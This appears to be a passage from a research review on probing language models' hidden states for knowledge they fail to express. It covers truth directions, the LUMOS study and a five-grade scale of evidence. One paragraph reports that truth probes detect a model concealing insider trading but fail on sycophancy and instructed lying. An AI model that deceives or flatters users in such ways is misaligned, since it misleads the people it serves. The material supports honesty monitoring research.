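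The factual advantage is small, and the probes themselves are weak. The published figures imply that, on the questions where the models disagree, probes on a model's own states had an average AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57. The test also disadvantages probes on the other model's states. A probe trained on Gemma's states learns that Llama tends to succeed when Gemma does, but on these questions exactly one of them succeeds. The advantage still suggests that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but its size isn't a reliable measure of that information.

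Much of the remaining signal comes from familiarity with the topic. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual collections.

These probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, but they don't identify the correct answer when the model is wrong. A good prediction from another model's states doesn't prove that the first model lacks the knowledge, since both may have learned the same fact. The comparison shows whether a signal is private to one model, and a private signal is good evidence that the probe uses information from that model and not just from the question.

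### How far truth directions generalise

A probe for truth in general should work on kinds of statement it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect statements that are true by definition, true of the world, logically valid, true within a story, or ethically right. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the others. Most also worked on some existing tests of deception, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading.

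The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, which aligned models represent largely along a different direction. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke that instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank these statements backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked agreement with the instruction would score near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently.

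A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each kind, so general truth directions exist. To show that specialised directions also exist, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones from the hidden states. New probes could still detect truth within one kind of statement but were close to chance on the others.

They also found out why some probes transfer and others don't. An ordinary cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that gives more weight to the ways in which the hidden states actually vary explained 98%:

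cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test data. The hidden states have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100, so two probes can have very different weights and still rank real examples similarly. The formula can't predict failure on a new task, because one of the two probes has to be trained on that task. A probe that works on every known kind of lie may therefore still miss a new kind.

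### From training text to answer

The second step, from readable to usable, is easier to study when we know whether the model encountered the fact. *LUMOS* checks this in OLMo 2, an open model family whose training text is public. The researchers wrote four-option questions about passages from that text, including some about names that appear in it only once. They based other questions on events after 25 March 2025, which the models could not have read about.

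The headline result is that the 7-billion-parameter model encodes rare facts with 84% separability but answers only 54% of the questions correctly. These two figures are not comparable. The 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to correct answers, so a useless probe that gave every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would match it. The study also includes a classifier that scores the hidden state for each of the four options and chooses the highest, and its accuracy can be compared more fairly with the model's. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

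| Questions | 7B model | 7B classifier | 32B model | 32B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts in the training data | 70.1 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 86.2 |
| Names that appear once in the training data | 53.6 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 79.4 |
| Current events after the cutoff | 47.5 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 75.0 |
| News quiz after the cutoff | 24.6 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 45.6 |

If the classifier's advantage came from stored facts that the model failed to express, it should shrink for later events. But it falls only from 22 points on rare names to 20 on current events for the 7B model, and it rises from 11 to 14 for the 32B model. Some of the later questions can be answered from older knowledge, which would explain why the models score above the 25% expected from guessing. It is at least as likely that the classifier also learned which options sound right.

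The scoring method probably adds to the gap. A model's accuracy is its average over eleven answers, ten of them sampled at random, whereas the classifier always outputs its top option. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the 7B model's accuracy on the rare names from 53.6% to 63.3%, closing nearly half the gap to the classifier, but made no difference for the 32B model.

*LUMOS* also asked the models to judge their own answers. The 32B model's judgments were 83.8% accurate on questions about academic texts from the training data and about 54% accurate on questions about later events. However, about 83% of the answers to the academic questions were correct, so approving every answer would have been about as accurate. For the later events, the researchers had kept only questions that all three model sizes consistently got wrong in an open-ended form. Without that filter, accuracy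 was 64% to 67%.

The study's design is more valuable than its headline figures, because the questions about later events provide a much-needed test of plausibility.

### Recognition is easier than production

Most of the probes in this section tested recognition, because the model had already read a candidate answer. Calderon and colleagues found a clear difference between recognition and production in models' outputs. Models had more trouble with reversed questions, such as naming the band that first played at the Boardwalk club, than with direct ones, such as naming the club where Oasis first played. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder. In a related pattern, the leading models had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones, but their recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for the rare facts.

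Giving the model a candidate answer helps it in two ways. Reading "Oasis" activates what the model has learned about Oasis, possibly including the club. The candidate also narrows the choice. Suppose a model wrongly approves only 1% of incorrect musicians. It would score very well on a four-option test, but among 10,000 musicians it would approve about 100 wrong ones, so it could not use this judgment to find the name without a short list of candidates.

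The answers that a probe ranked first but that models never produced in 1,000 attempts are therefore evidence only that the models can recognize those answers. A better test of whether a model can produce an answer would be a probe that picks the correct name from a large set of possible names after the model has read only the question.

### Proofs and programs

The difference between checking an answer and producing one is greater for skills that take many steps. Checking that 23 × 47 is 1,081 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors takes a search. Judging a finished proof likewise takes only one yes-or-no token, and guessing is right half the time, but writing the proof takes a long series of correct choices. If a model gets each of 40 steps right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes the whole proof only about 30% of the time.

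A probe on the prompt also can't detect a result the model hasn't computed yet. In the logic experiments of Villuri and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but strict judges accepted few of the conclusions models wrote themselves.

For such skills, repeated attempts are better evidence than a probe. *LUMOS* compared two 7B versions of OLMo 2 on school mathematics problems. The version with only supervised fine-tuning solved 17.8% of the problems in a single attempt, but at least one of eight attempts was right on 69.1%. The other version, trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, solved 74.3% in a single attempt. The supervised version could evidently produce many of the solutions, but not reliably, although reinforcement learning may also have added some skill.

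The same did not happen with programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the supervised version solved 42.0% in a single attempt and the other version 40.6%. Training that makes one multi-step skill reliable may not do the same for another.

### Readable but not used

The network may also represent a fact accurately and ignore it, as in the made-up model whose later layers never used the third number. Ying and colleagues looked for this in Llama-8B by steering along their truth directions while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in

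log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The wrong answer was of the same type as the correct one, such as another person's name. The specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, although it was the better detector across all kinds of statement. The directions had almost no effect where the model had started out favouring the wrong answer, so they strengthened answers the model already preferred but did not bring out withheld ones.

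One explanation from Ying and colleagues is that the general direction is a combination that a probe can find but the network doesn't use. The result may also depend on the test, which covers only factual questions, while the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of three aligned models, using ordinary sentences, then used the maps to transfer probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC. The steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and lost more than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models seem to resemble each other more in what probes can read from their hidden states than in how their outputs respond to steering, though imperfect maps could explain some of the loss.

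### Five grades of evidence

Evidence that a probe has found an ability the model could use is stronger when it rules out more alternative explanations. The table gives an example of each grade of evidence and the main doubt about it.

| Grade | Example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable by a probe | A classifier picks the right option for 76% of OLMo 2's rarest facts (*LUMOS*) | It does nearly as well against the model on events after the cutoff |
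| 2. Readable beyond the logits and beyond another model's states | In Gemma 2 9B, a probe ranks answers better than output scores do (Gekhman and colleagues), and the model's own states predict its successes better than other models' states do (*Masked by Consensus*) | The two comparisons come from different experiments |
| 3. Causally used | Adding a truth direction makes Llama judge a false statement true (Du and colleagues) | The direction controls the verdict and doesn't retrieve the fact |
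| 4. Expressible through one general intervention | One new threshold raises a small Qwen3 model from 50% to 81% on new logical structures (Villuri and colleagues) | The threshold works poorly for some other wordings |
| 5. Stable on new tasks | Directions found on TruthfulQA raise accuracy on trivia, search queries and exams (Li and colleagues) | The gains are under five points, with no random directions for comparison |

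A result can reach a higher grade without passing every lower one. The small Qwen3 model's ability is usable, so the new threshold reaches grade 4, but the case for grade 2 isn't strong because most of the signal was already in the model's logits. The same applies to the helium question, where deleting the user's opinion gives better evidence of the ability than any probe.

The grade needed also depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to flag false statements needs a signal that stays accurate on new kinds of input, but the model doesn't have to use that signal. A claim that a model could answer better than it does requires at least grade 4, and a claim about a general ability requires grade 5. None of the results in the table firmly establishes grade 5.

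### Evidence from the leading models

Almost all of these results come from open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, because outside researchers need the weights to read the hidden states. Some developers have published results on their own models in 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify the user's request rather than look for an answer that Gemini withholds. They also had difficulty with new conditions, since probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the researchers changed their design. Anthropic's work with lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more relevant to this question, because it recovered intermediate steps, such as "Mars", that the model did not state.

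The most direct evidence about factual recall in the leading models still comes from their outputs, as in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. Only the models' developers can test whether a probe, given the question alone, could pick out the facts that these models store but fail to recall.
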